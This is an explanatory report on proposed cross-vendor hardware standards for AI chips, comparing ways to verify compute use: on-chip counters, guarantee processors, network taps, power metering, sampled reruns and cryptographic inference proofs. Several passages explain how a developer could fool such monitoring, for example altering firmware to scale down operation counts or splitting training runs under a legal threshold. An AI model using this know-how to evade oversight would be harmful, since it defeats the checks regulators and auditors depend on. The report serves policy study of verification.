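# Shared certified hardware standards for AI computing and monitoring across chipmakers

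## What a shared hardware standard for AI computing would be

A shared hardware standard for AI computing would be a published document, accepted by competing companies, that specifies how the chips, servers and networks behind large AI models connect to each other, or how they report on their own operation. With certification, an authorised body also checks products against the standard and confirms which ones comply.

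Two groups want a shared hardware standard, and they have mostly worked separately. Data-centre engineers want equipment from different makers to fit together. Researchers who study how governments and companies might control AI want outsiders to be able to check what a company's computers have been doing. Both would have to work with the same equipment.

### The equipment, from the chip outward

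An accelerator is a chip built to run AI calculations, which consist mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. The Nvidia H100, which began shipping in late 2022, is the usual point of reference.

The chip sits in a package, a sealed unit that also holds stacks of very fast memory. Keeping the memory this close matters because a processor that has to wait for data from further away spends much of its time idle. A package can also hold more than one piece of processing silicon. Each unit of Blackwell, Nvidia's generation after the H100, contains two. Chiplets are pieces designed to be combined with others, and some companies would like to mix chiplets from several suppliers in one package. Arm, which designs processors that other firms build, has offered a specification for this to the Open Compute Project (OCP), where data-centre operators and their suppliers publish shared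 hardware designs. According to Awad, in *Arm Sets the Standard for Open, Converged AI Data Centers*, the specification applies to any processor family.

A server board holds the packages and a general-purpose host processor that assigns them work. A typical H100 server has eight accelerators. The board also has a management controller, a small separate computer that keeps running when the host processor is off. It reads temperatures and power draw, and lets staff restart or update the machine remotely. Much of the telemetry that operators collect (measurements of the hardware's own operation) passes through this controller.

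Two networks operate above the level of the server. The scale-up network uses very fast links to make a group of accelerators work almost as one machine. Nvidia's version, NVLink, joins 72 Blackwell chips in a rack. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, describes this rack as by far the most popular form of the product. UALink is an open specification for the same type of network. The scale-out network joins many such groups into a cluster, over Ethernet or a similar technology. A cluster of 10,000 Blackwell chips would fill 139 racks, with the scale-up network inside each rack and the scale-out network between them. Both networks can use the same technology. OpenAI (2025) announced that its systems with the chip company Broadcom would use Ethernet for both.

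Power and cooling systems support all this hardware. Ten thousand H100 chips, rated at 700 watts each, would draw 7 megawatts, and the whole building would draw roughly twice that, including the servers, networks and cooling.

### Who designs the accelerators

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* concentrates on five designers, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. It compares chips of unequal power in H100-equivalents, found by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. Google's seventh-generation chip counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The table gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 from Voronoi's chart *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which uses this unit. The shares are calculated from the chart's figures.

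| Designer | Accelerators | Shipments, Q4 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | H100, Blackwell and other GPUs | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | TPU | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | Instinct GPUs | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | Ascend | 132,000 | 2.9% |

These numbers are uncertain. Few of the companies publish sales by chip, and most of Epoch AI's estimates have a range of about a factor of two, with Amazon's the least certain. The unit also measures a chip's theoretical performance, which can differ considerably from its performance in use. The ranking at the top is probably right, but the order of AMD and Amazon could be wrong. Epoch AI has since added Cambricon, a second Chinese designer.

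Several companies that train and run large AI models design their own chips and also use other companies' chips. Google designs the TPU and was the largest owner of AI computing at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to those chips. It also rents out Nvidia's GPUs through its cloud business, as Amazon does alongside its own Trainium. In June 2026 OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, an accelerator for running finished models rather than training them. It still uses other companies' hardware. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* describes a "wide variety of hardware" at OpenAI, other leading developers and the big cloud companies.

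Even a single product can involve several companies. Google designs the TPU's overall architecture, Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip. For Jalapeño, OpenAI designed the accelerator, Broadcom turned the design into a chip and supplied the networking, Celestica contributed the boards and racks, and AMD processors act as hosts. Anyone writing a standard has to decide which of these firms is responsible for each part of the standard.

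Another difficulty is that chips can be developed faster than a standard can be agreed. OpenAI (2026) reports that Jalapeño went from initial design to release for manufacturing in nine months, which it believes is a record. If a committee took two years to agree on a text, some of the chips in use at publication could have been designed after it started work.

### Four stages, with Wi-Fi as the example

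A standard that works has gone through four stages, though people often use the word for a document alone. Wi-Fi is a familiar example of all four.

The IEEE, an engineers' association, published the first version of its wireless networking specification, 802.11, in 1997. The specification left options open and allowed different readings, so two products could both follow it and still fail to work together. In 1999 a group of companies formed what is now the Wi-Fi Alliance to address this. Laboratories authorised by the alliance give each device a conformance test, which checks whether it does what the specification requires. A device that passes is certified and may carry the alliance's logo. Adoption followed as makers of laptops and routers built the technology in and buyers came to expect it.

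AI data-centre announcements tend to concern the first stage. *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that at OCP's October 2026 summit, Nvidia contributed rack and compute-tray designs from Vera Rubin, the platform that follows Blackwell. Other companies can now build racks and trays to these designs, but the accelerators inside remain Nvidia's own, and publishing a design does not certify any product. Arm's chiplet document is also at the first stage.

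Wi-Fi also shows that a product can pass a conformance test and still be insecure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on WPA2, the encryption scheme that certified Wi-Fi devices then used. The weakness was in the specification, so a device could be vulnerable because it followed the specification correctly. Finding such a flaw takes a security evaluation, in which a laboratory tests whether a product resists defined attacks.

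### Interoperability and monitoring

The first aim of a shared standard is interoperability, meaning that parts from different makers work together. This mainly benefits buyers. Published estimates for one 72-chip Blackwell rack range from about $2.6 million to $3.5 million, so the 139 racks in the example above would cost between about $360 million and $490 million. A customer who has spent that much on NVLink cannot simply add AMD's accelerators to the same scale-up network the next year. Common interfaces reduce this cost of switching, known as lock-in, and also save time. Faye (2026) reports in *Hardware interoperability* that Siamak Tavallaei of Samsung believes open specifications can cut the time needed to integrate hardware in the largest data centres from a year to months. This is a supplier's estimate with no measured comparison behind it, though some time saving seems plausible.

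The second aim is monitoring. An outside party should be able to trust a report about the hardware and its use, but at present outsiders mostly take a company's word. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train, and the developers supply that figure themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found that none had an independent technical means of checking such figures. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026 and found that few of their developers had published even what hardware they trained on.

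A monitoring report might go to a regulator, a foreign government or a competitor, and the hardware's owner may have good reason to distrust any of them. One precedent for this worry is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted as a security device but which contained a back door that let officials access private data. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, generally favours building verification features into chips, but its *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) cites the Clipper chip as a warning.

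The engineers' project would not by itself deliver the regulators' one, because a common telemetry format does not ensure that the reported figures are accurate. Suppose all chipmakers agree on one format in which each accelerator reports how many operations it has performed. A developer trains a model for 60 days on 10,000 accelerators, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Sixty days is 5.18 million seconds, so the run uses about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold. But the developer has altered the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls each chip, so that it multiplies the count by 0.4 before sending it. The auditor receives a total of 8.3 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. Every message still follows the agreed format, and a conformance test on a new chip would not have detected the problem, because the firmware was altered after the chip left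 the factory.

Interoperability faults rarely stay hidden like this, because when two devices implement a protocol differently, the link fails and both owners want it fixed. A false count leaves the cluster running normally, and the only person who knows about it benefits from it.

Present hardware is close to this example. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic on its links. Ansari judges them the cheapest starting point for metering but also the weakest against a dishonest owner, because they were designed for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces. Attestation, a signed report by which a chip proves its identity and the firmware it runs, would help against the altered firmware. This depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret from its owner. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) warns that commercial versions of such features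 are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and a data-centre owner has both the resources and the access.

CNAS and Ansari disagree about how much work lies between the two aims. CNAS says chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia already contain many of the necessary parts, and it thinks leading firms could harden them in 18 months to four years. Ansari accepts that range for development but estimates that it would take a further four years to get enough of the new chips into service. Ansari also classes on-chip metering as plausible but without a working prototype.

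The aims also differ in how many makers need to take part. Two makers who agree on a link benefit even if nobody else joins, but a monitoring scheme that omits a maker lets customers use that maker's chips for computing they don't want to report. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how countries might enforce an agreement on AI, the parties must verify all computing above an agreed threshold and must first specify which chips count. Based on figures for late 2025, a scheme covering only Nvidia's chips would have missed about a third of the capacity shipped, and one that also covered Google's would have missed 13%.

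Monitoring still needs some interoperability. Without common formats, an auditor would need a separate tool for every chipmaker, and probably for every generation of chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the variety of chip designs and network layouts as an open problem, along with tampering and owners' privacy. A few researchers would avoid relying on the chips at all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes gathering evidence from the network when there is no single processor that both sides trust.

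### Whether such a standard already exists

Searches of the web, research papers and news up to early December 2026 found no certified monitoring standard that covers accelerators from several makers, though they could have missed a draft inside a standards body. What does exist falls short of such a standard, which is consistent with the search results.

Nvidia already has monitoring software in use, called Fleet Intelligence, which dates from 2025. On 30 November 2026 the company said that specialist GPU cloud providers outside the United States would have to run it. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is around 1.4% of the roughly seven million GPUs from its two latest generations that Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025, and a smaller share of the total today. Accounts differ on who uses it. Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid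 security concerns* describes customers using it to prove the identity and location of their chips to US export officials, while TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* describes Nvidia doing the verifying. Either way, Nvidia makes both the chips and the software that verifies them, and the scheme does not cover AMD's or Google's accelerators. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that the Chip Security Act had been cleared for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The act could increase demand for such tools.

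The closest thing to a joint effort is for a different component, the hardware security module, which is a protected circuit that stores cryptographic keys. In 2026 Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle set up an OCP working group on a module to be installed inside each server. They want it to meet FIPS 140-3 Level 3, a US government standard with an established testing programme. The effort therefore has several companies, an open specification and a route to certification, and no accelerator-monitoring proposal has all three. Investing News Network's *Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle Establish OCP Working Group* gave October 2026 as the target for a first draft, with version 1.0 to follow. The group's charter covers storing and managing keys in the server but does not cover counting an accelerator's operations.

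## Deciding what outsiders should be able to check, and where to measure it

Anyone writing a monitoring standard must first choose which claims about a developer's hardware outsiders should be able to check. Most of what the proposals ask for involves checking four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who has to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| A site holds a certain number of chips | A list of chip identities, an inspection, the site's power draw | Export authorities, other governments |
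| A job used a certain amount of computing | A count of operations for that job, and an account of what the other chips were doing | A regulator applying a threshold |
| A job was training a model, or was serving users | Patterns in power use and network traffic, or a record of the code that ran | Regulators, parties to a treaty |
| A particular model produced an answer | A fingerprint of the model's weights (its learned numbers) and something tying the answer to them | Customers, auditors, safety evaluators |

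### What makes each claim hard to check

An inspector can count chips by walking through a building with a list of serial numbers. The building's electricity supply also limits how much computing power it can run. *How to Catch a GPU* equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but newer chips do more work per watt, so estimating the limit requires knowing which chips are inside. Undeclared sites are a bigger problem, because a hardware standard only covers chips that somebody has declared or found. Satellite images can reveal a site of 10 megawatts or more by its large cooling plant, but at a tenth of that size the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. That detection threshold comes from one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

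Measuring the computing in a job requires deciding where the job begins and ends. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, then enlarge it and train it further with another 4 × 10^24. Neither run crosses the EU threshold, but the total of 1.3 × 10^25 does. Ansari lists this kind of expansion as a known loophole, along with fine-tuning and copying abilities from a larger model. A count of operations would therefore need to come with a fingerprint of the job's starting weights.

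Telling training from other work looks easier. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw, network traffic and memory use. If that accuracy applied equally to all jobs, and 50 of a cloud company's 1,000 jobs were training, the classifier would flag about 47 of the 50 and about 47 of the other 950, so about half its alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against developers who disguise their jobs. Training can also look like serving users, because it now often has a model generate large amounts of text and learn from the results.

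Checking which model ran has the widest commercial appeal. A provider can save money by sending requests to a smaller model or a compressed copy, and the customer, who sees only text, may not notice. Evaluators also want to know whether the public is getting the model they tested. Participants at a 2026 workshop on AI verification gave this problem considerable attention, and *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of the event, describes it as tractable with current methods. The same check could also help developers detect an insider who had tampered with a model in use.

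*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between declared and undeclared computing, and this distinction applies to all four claims. Suppose a developer with 10,000 chips declares a job on 6,000 of them and says the other 4,000 were idle. An auditor could confirm every detail of the declared job and learn nothing about the 4,000. Someone also has to account for those chips, and several of the methods below cannot do that alone.

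### Inside the accelerator, or in a processor beside it

The most direct way to count operations is on the chip that performs them. A counter adds them up as they run, and a protected circuit signs the total with a secret key. The host computer passes the signed record to the auditor, who checks the signature and uses attestation to confirm that nobody has altered the firmware.

The circuits can be small. One design that Ansari describes spreads 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they use less than 400 million transistors, or under half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and when the allowance runs out, the block halts the part of the chip it controls. Having thousands of blocks provides redundancy, but they are exposed, with no common protective boundary. The design also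 lets whoever issues the allowances switch off the chip, which goes far beyond checking a claim. Baker and colleagues suggest that where a verification tool can also enforce rules, several parties should have to approve its use.

Verifying the manufactured chip is harder. A chipmaker can publish a good design and manufacture something slightly different, and Baker and colleagues list scanning a finished chip to confirm that its layout matches the published design as an unsolved task. A regulator might trust its own country's chipmaker without such a scan, but a rival government would not.

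The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) proposal moves the trusted part off the accelerator and into a separate "guarantee processor" in the same sealed enclosure. All instructions and data going in or out pass through this processor, which counts operations, encrypts and signs outgoing data, and can produce a record that certain operations did not take place. If someone opens the enclosure, sensors trigger erasure of its secret keys or blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. The proposal recommends building the processor from open-source security designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, so that anyone can inspect its logic.

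Ansari points out that one guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks but is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much routing all of the accelerator's traffic through this processor would slow it down. FlexHEG's proposers are confident that some version is feasible, but say that early versions may have to compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years. Ansari classifies FlexHEG as a form of on-chip metering, while Baker and colleagues give it as an example of an off-chip network tap. Either label is defensible, because the processor is separate from the accelerator's silicon but has to sit right next to it.

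### On the network cables

A large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. A network tap is a device on the cables that records this traffic. The developer declares what the chips were doing and hands over the code, data and weights to a small cluster that both the developer and the auditor trust. That cluster works out the traffic the declared job should have produced, and the auditor compares it with the tap's record. Traffic that the declared job doesn't account for points to undeclared work.

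Nvidia rates the scale-up network of a 72-chip Blackwell rack at 130 terabytes per second, or 11 exabytes a day at full capacity. A tap can't store that much data, so it would have to compute short fingerprints of the traffic as it passes. It could instead watch only the scale-out network between racks, which carries far less traffic, but it would then miss any job that fits inside one rack, and many models can be served from a single rack.

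According to Baker and colleagues, no one can yet take all the traffic from a cluster and show that the cluster ran only the claimed job. Someone also has to design suitable taps or identify existing devices that would work. The traffic can include pieces of a model's weights and its users' data, so a tap would need at least as much protection as the cluster it monitors. The *Fingerprinting* proposal mentioned earlier takes this general approach.

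### At the power supply

Power monitoring depends least on the chipmaker, because utilities and data-centre operators already meter the electricity. A long training run is recognisable by its high, sustained consumption. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts.

A power meter could have helped detect the altered firmware in the earlier example, where a developer used 2.1 × 10^25 operations and reported 8.3 × 10^24. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at its peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 10,000 of them could perform 5.2 × 10^25 operations in 60 days. The true count is 40% of that maximum and the false one is 16%. If the meter showed the chips running near full power for the whole period, an auditor could reasonably ask why the reported count was so low.

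The developer might answer that its code was inefficient, and the meter's readings could not be used to disprove this. Doing so would require a good estimate of how efficiently a particular job can run on a particular cluster and how much power it should draw. Baker and colleagues list making such estimates as an open research problem. Power readings alone also cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises a false alarm.

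### Rerunning a sample of the work

An auditor can also check a declared job by repeating part of it, which is called recomputation. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in each interval. The auditor picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved weights on the same data, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy.

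Suppose the 60-day run consists of 1,440 one-hour segments, and the auditor repeats 60 of them. If the developer has misreported 5% of the segments, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it has misreported only 1%, the chance falls to about 45%, and the auditor would need to repeat around 300 segments to get back to 95%. Repeating 60 segments takes 600,000 chip-hours, or 25 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s.

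Shorter segments take much less time to check, because the chance of detection depends on how many segments the auditor repeats and hardly on their length. With one-minute segments, the same 60 checks would take 10 hours. But the developer would have to save the weights 86,400 times, which at 2 terabytes per copy would take up about 173 petabytes, compared with 2.9 petabytes for hourly copies.

Accelerators mostly use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that the outcome can change with the software routine, the number of requests in a batch and the order of additions. Auditors therefore can't require exact matches, and the tolerance they allow gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat. The tolerance can be fairly tight, at least for checking answers to users. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, describes a method called DiFR that distinguished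 a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. DiFR requires the checker to hold the model's weights and the full text of the conversation, which developers with private models won't hand to a customer.

Rerunning also misses any jobs the developer did not declare. Baker and colleagues therefore pair it with power readings, so that the declared jobs have to add up to the computing that the site's electricity use implies. A developer could still design code or data that passes a partial rerun while hiding something, and they list tests for this as another open problem.

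### Comparing the options

The readiness column below draws on Ansari and on Baker and colleagues. The other columns are judgements based on how each method works.

| Where to measure | Dependence on the chipmaker | Fit to installed chips | Secrets exposed | Resistance to tampering | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the accelerator | High: its design, keys and firmware | Existing counters only | Few, if the chip reports only totals | Weak for existing counters, unproven for new designs | Needs research and development |
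| Processor beside it (FlexHEG) | Medium: it must connect to the chip | Strongest versions need new hardware around the chip | Few outside the enclosure | Aims to withstand the owner, untested | Needs research and development |
| Network cables | Medium: it must read the links | Possible as an addition | Many, unless the analysis stays sealed | Depends on guarding the cables and the tap | Tap hardware and analysis both unsolved |
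| Power supply | Low | Good | Few | Meter is easy to guard, but dummy work can mislead it | Usable now for coarse detection |
| Rerunning a sample | Low, but needs comparable chips | Good | Many: weights, code and data go to a trusted cluster | Good for declared work if spoofing tests exist | Needs research and development |

Ansari's 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. "Deployable" means that working systems or functional prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that only engineering remains. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Ansari rates power monitoring, physical inspection and cloud companies' billing records as deployable for at least some uses. On-chip metering, FlexHEG and methods for proving how a model was trained are rated as requiring research and development. On-chip metering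 still lacks a prototype, and the protocols for the training proofs are immature. The taxonomy has no separate entry for network taps.

Ansari concludes from the ratings that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least mature. The taxonomy makes the requirement somewhat easier to meet by arguing that governance hardware should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' methods do, but need not prevent it. That seems right for a standard, since no chip is likely to resist a determined government with unlimited physical access.

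Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One is security features in the chip, two use devices outside it (network taps, and sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They judge that on-chip features might eventually leave the smallest margin of error, that outside devices are the best way to deal with existing chips, and that the human layers are closest to ready. They also expect that both on-chip features and outside devices could be circumvented until there is substantial progress on the open problems. Their assessment draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews, and it had not been formally peer reviewed when it appeared in 2025.

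*How to Catch a GPU* records what eight proposals for international agreements include, though it does not rate readiness. Seven call for on-site inspectors. Four include on-chip mechanisms, the same four include off-chip ones, and three include rerunning declared work. The proposals that include technical measures therefore mostly combine several.

### What cryptographic proof alone would cost

All the methods described so far require trusting a device or a cluster that reruns the work. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights and attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone can then check that the answer came from those weights without seeing them.

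On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype of this idea. Its Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model, which uses about 17 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of one). On one H100 the system proves about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor needs around 17 seconds to check it.

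This is a large advance on earlier systems. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison with one of them, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. Still, Help Net Security puts the new system's GPU time at about 72 times that of vLLM, a common program for running models, and at about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Song gives nearly the same range and specifies that the baseline is the time taken to process a prompt, as does Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Processing a prompt takes less GPU time per token than writing the answer, because the chip handles many prompt tokens at once but writes the answer one token at a time. The multiple would probably be lower if measured against the total GPU time for serving.

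Even so, a service that uses 1,000 GPUs to process prompts would need another 72,000 to 94,000 to prove all of that work. If it proved one request in a thousand, chosen at random after it had answered, it would need another 72 to 94. Hardware-based trust adds far less computing. Song cites tests in which the H100's confidential-computing mode, which isolates a job and allows attestation, reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 requests running at once and by 15.4% with one. But the customer has to trust Nvidia's keys and firmware, and Song notes that this approach does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A proof doesn't require trust in any chipmaker, which makes it attractive for a standard covering all of them.

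FlashProve also proves less than a customer might assume. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, a small fraction of a long conversation. Unlike ordinary services, the version of the model it covers uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the likeliest next token. Ticong reports that of 192 replies generated in the usual way, none matched that version's top choice at every position. An honest provider running its normal software would therefore fail the strict check. FlashProve also has a looser check, which gives weaker assurance. The proof hides the model's weights but not its architecture. By default, it checks only one generated token per request.

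Solberg's Sable proves a complete reply, including how the model sampled each word, but this takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the reply. For a 4,096-token request on a model with 32 billion parameters, the proof costs about 6.4 cents. Sable does not hide the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them, so for now it suits only open models. The provider also has to serve Sable's whole-number version of the model, which does slightly worse on standard tests.

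Song's FlashProve-Next is designed to leave the normal software unchanged and prove only randomly chosen pieces of each calculation. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work raises the number of pieces from 315 to 2,073 and requires about 6.6 times as much proving work. Even at the default limit, and on a very small model, a proof took about 103 times as long as the reply. Song therefore relies on proving no more than 1% of replies. The paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026, and some of its security arguments are unfinished.

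Purpose-built hardware could make proving more efficient, but there may be no single bottleneck to fix. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that the most demanding part of the work depends on the proof system and the length of the input, and that memory capacity limits what a machine can prove before data movement limits its speed.

Even a proof that took little computation would settle only one of the four claims. Song writes that the proof is about possessing a valid record of the calculation, "not about which GPU executed what". It can show that a named model produced a reply, but not how many chips a site has or what the rest of them were doing.

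### A feature in every chip or a common device outside

A standard could therefore require the same monitoring feature in every accelerator, or it could define one device that works alongside any accelerator. A feature inside the chip could monitor in more detail than any outside instrument, because every operation happens there. Cloud customers already want secure boot and confidential computing for their own reasons, and chipmakers have begun to supply them. The built-in feature would also need little extra circuitry, and data centres would have no additional devices to install and guard.

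Timing is the main weakness. If chipmakers agreed on a feature in 2027, Ansari's estimates for development and rollout suggest it would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and 2035. Chips already in service would lack it, as would chips from any maker that refused to adopt it. An auditor would also have to trust several chipmakers instead of one device.

The best argument for an outside device is that engineers from several countries could examine one published design, build it in a factory they all accept, and attach it to chips from any maker. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that such chip-independent measures might cover accelerators with no security features of their own, though it leaves open whether they would cover every case. A government could also require the device without persuading a foreign chipmaker to redesign anything. But the device can measure only what crosses the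 chip's boundary, and there is not yet a reliable way to work out from that what the chip was doing.

The better choice probably depends on who has to believe the result. A regulator overseeing a mostly compliant domestic developer could accept a signed count from the chip, and the low running cost would matter to everyone involved. Two rival governments would need something both had inspected, because a signed count would leave one of them relying on the other's chipmaker. Power metering and sampled reruns could begin sooner in both cases, since they don't need a new chip.

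An outside device would still need some help from chipmakers. Its designers need to know the format of the traffic on the links, which differs between NVLink, UALink and Google's own network. If a chipmaker keeps its format private, or encrypts the links with keys that nobody else holds, the device might be unable to interpret the traffic.

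## Choosing a standards body and its rules on patents, antitrust and membership

Nvidia alone decides what goes into the NVLink specification, while UALink's specification belongs to a consortium with a board, membership fees and a patent policy. A monitoring standard would also need an organization to manage it, and the candidates differ in who votes, who pays, who can read drafts and how long the work takes. For bodies that publish many standards, the last column of the table is based on a typical or well-known project.

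| Forum | Who votes | Who pays | Who may read drafts | Time to first specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Countries, one vote each | National standards bodies | National experts, then the public in many countries | About three years for a typical project |
| IEEE | Usually individual engineers | Participants and their employers | Working-group participants | Wi-Fi: 1990 to 1997 |
| PCI-SIG | Member companies | Members | All members | 1992 to 1993 |
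| UALink | Board and working-group members | Members, at two rates | Contributor members | May 2024 to April 2025 |
| Ultra Ethernet | Steering and General members | Members, at several rates | Members | July 2023 to June 2025 |
| Open Compute Project | Project participants and a steering committee | Corporate members and sponsors | Anyone, for most projects | April 2011, on the day of launch |
| Agreement among suppliers | The founding companies | The founding companies | The founding companies | QSFP-DD network module: within 2016 |
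| NIST | Nobody: the agency decides after public comment | US taxpayers | Anyone | AES encryption: 1997 to 2001 |

### Who controls the text

ISO and IEC, the international organisations that run a joint committee on computing standards, give each country one vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the countries taking an active part approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Nvidia has no vote and can only try to influence the American position. China's vote counts as much as the United States', so this route suits a standard that rival governments must both accept, though it is probably slow. At IEEE a draft needs 75% approval, and the voters are usually individual engineers, so a large company can send more of them than a small one.

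Formal bodies can also adopt specifications that other groups have finished. The Trusted Computing Group, a consortium, wrote the specification for the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in most PCs, and ISO and IEC adopted it in 2009.

In a consortium, companies pay for access. PCI-SIG, which maintains the PCI Express connection between accelerators and host processors, has one class of member. PCI-SIG (2024) reported 1,000 member companies, any of which could run for the board and review specifications during development. UALink has two classes. Under the UALink Consortium's *Participation Agreement*, a Contributor pays $25,000 in the first year and $15,000 a year after that, while an Adopter pays $5,000 and then $3,000. *The Membership Advantage*, by the consortium's chair, Bowman, lists access to intermediate drafts as a benefit for Contributors only, so an auditor that wanted to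 comment before the text was final would have to pay the higher fee. Bowman lists no board seat at either level.

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which is adapting Ethernet for AI clusters, uses ready-made legal agreements from the Joint Development Foundation. Under the October 2024 version of its charter, members try to reach consensus. If they can't, a decision needs approval from three-quarters of those who have attended at least half of the last four meetings. If ten Steering Members qualify, eight have to approve, so three companies can block a decision. The Steering Committee makes the final decision on every specification. The consortium's *Membership* page lists General membership at $20,000 a year and Contributor membership at $5,000, both excluding Linux Foundation dues. Contributors can submit technical proposals but cannot take part in the three-quarters votes, and no member may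 publish drafts without approval.

The charter also limits the consortium to specifications intended "solely to enable products to interoperate". That covers signals about network congestion but probably not a counter that reports a developer's total computing to a regulator, so the members would have to amend the charter before starting on one. Anyone hoping to add monitoring to an existing consortium's work should first check its charter for a similar clause.

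The Open Compute Project works in the open and can accept competing designs, which makes it quick but doesn't settle which design everybody will use. A supplier agreement is narrower. A few companies agree on the shape and connections of one part so that buyers can get it from any of them, as companies did for the QSFP-DD module that plugs into network switches and later for optical links between accelerators. Such an agreement suits a connector, but auditors would have no say in it.

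CNAS recommends that NIST, the US government's standards agency, develop security standards for AI hardware together with industry, IEEE and ISO. NIST's best work has been very open, as when it published the candidate designs for the AES encryption standard and invited anyone to attack them. But in 2014 it withdrew a random-number generator from its recommendations, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency had weakened the generator. If NIST alone wrote the rules for a monitoring circuit, a foreign government could reasonably cite that episode as a reason to distrust them.

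The fastest bodies in the table mostly started from a design one founder already had. Intel brought PCI, Facebook brought its servers, and AMD contributed its own link protocol to UALink. Ultra Ethernet had more to invent. It aimed to publish in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ultra Ethernet Consortium adds 45 new members in five months*, but published in June 2025. Even PCI-SIG, with three decades of practice, does not expect to finish the next version of PCI Express until 2028, as Signal Integrity Journal's *The PCIe 8.0 Specification, Version 0.3 is Now Available to Members* reports. No company has a working on-chip meter to contribute, so in any forum a metering specification would probably take longer than UALink's eleven months.

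### Patents

A standard can require a technique that somebody has patented. Before the text is final, a chipmaker that dislikes the patent owner's price can argue for another technique. Once the chipmaker has designed its chips around the standard, the owner can charge extra because redesigning them would be expensive, a practice called hold-up.

Standards bodies try to prevent hold-up by having participants disclose relevant patents early. Rambus, a memory designer, belonged to the memory industry's standards body, JEDEC, in the early 1990s while it was preparing patent claims on features that JEDEC later adopted. It then demanded royalties from memory makers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruled in 2006 that Rambus had deceived JEDEC. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 2008 and doubted that JEDEC's loosely written policy had required Rambus to disclose its plans.

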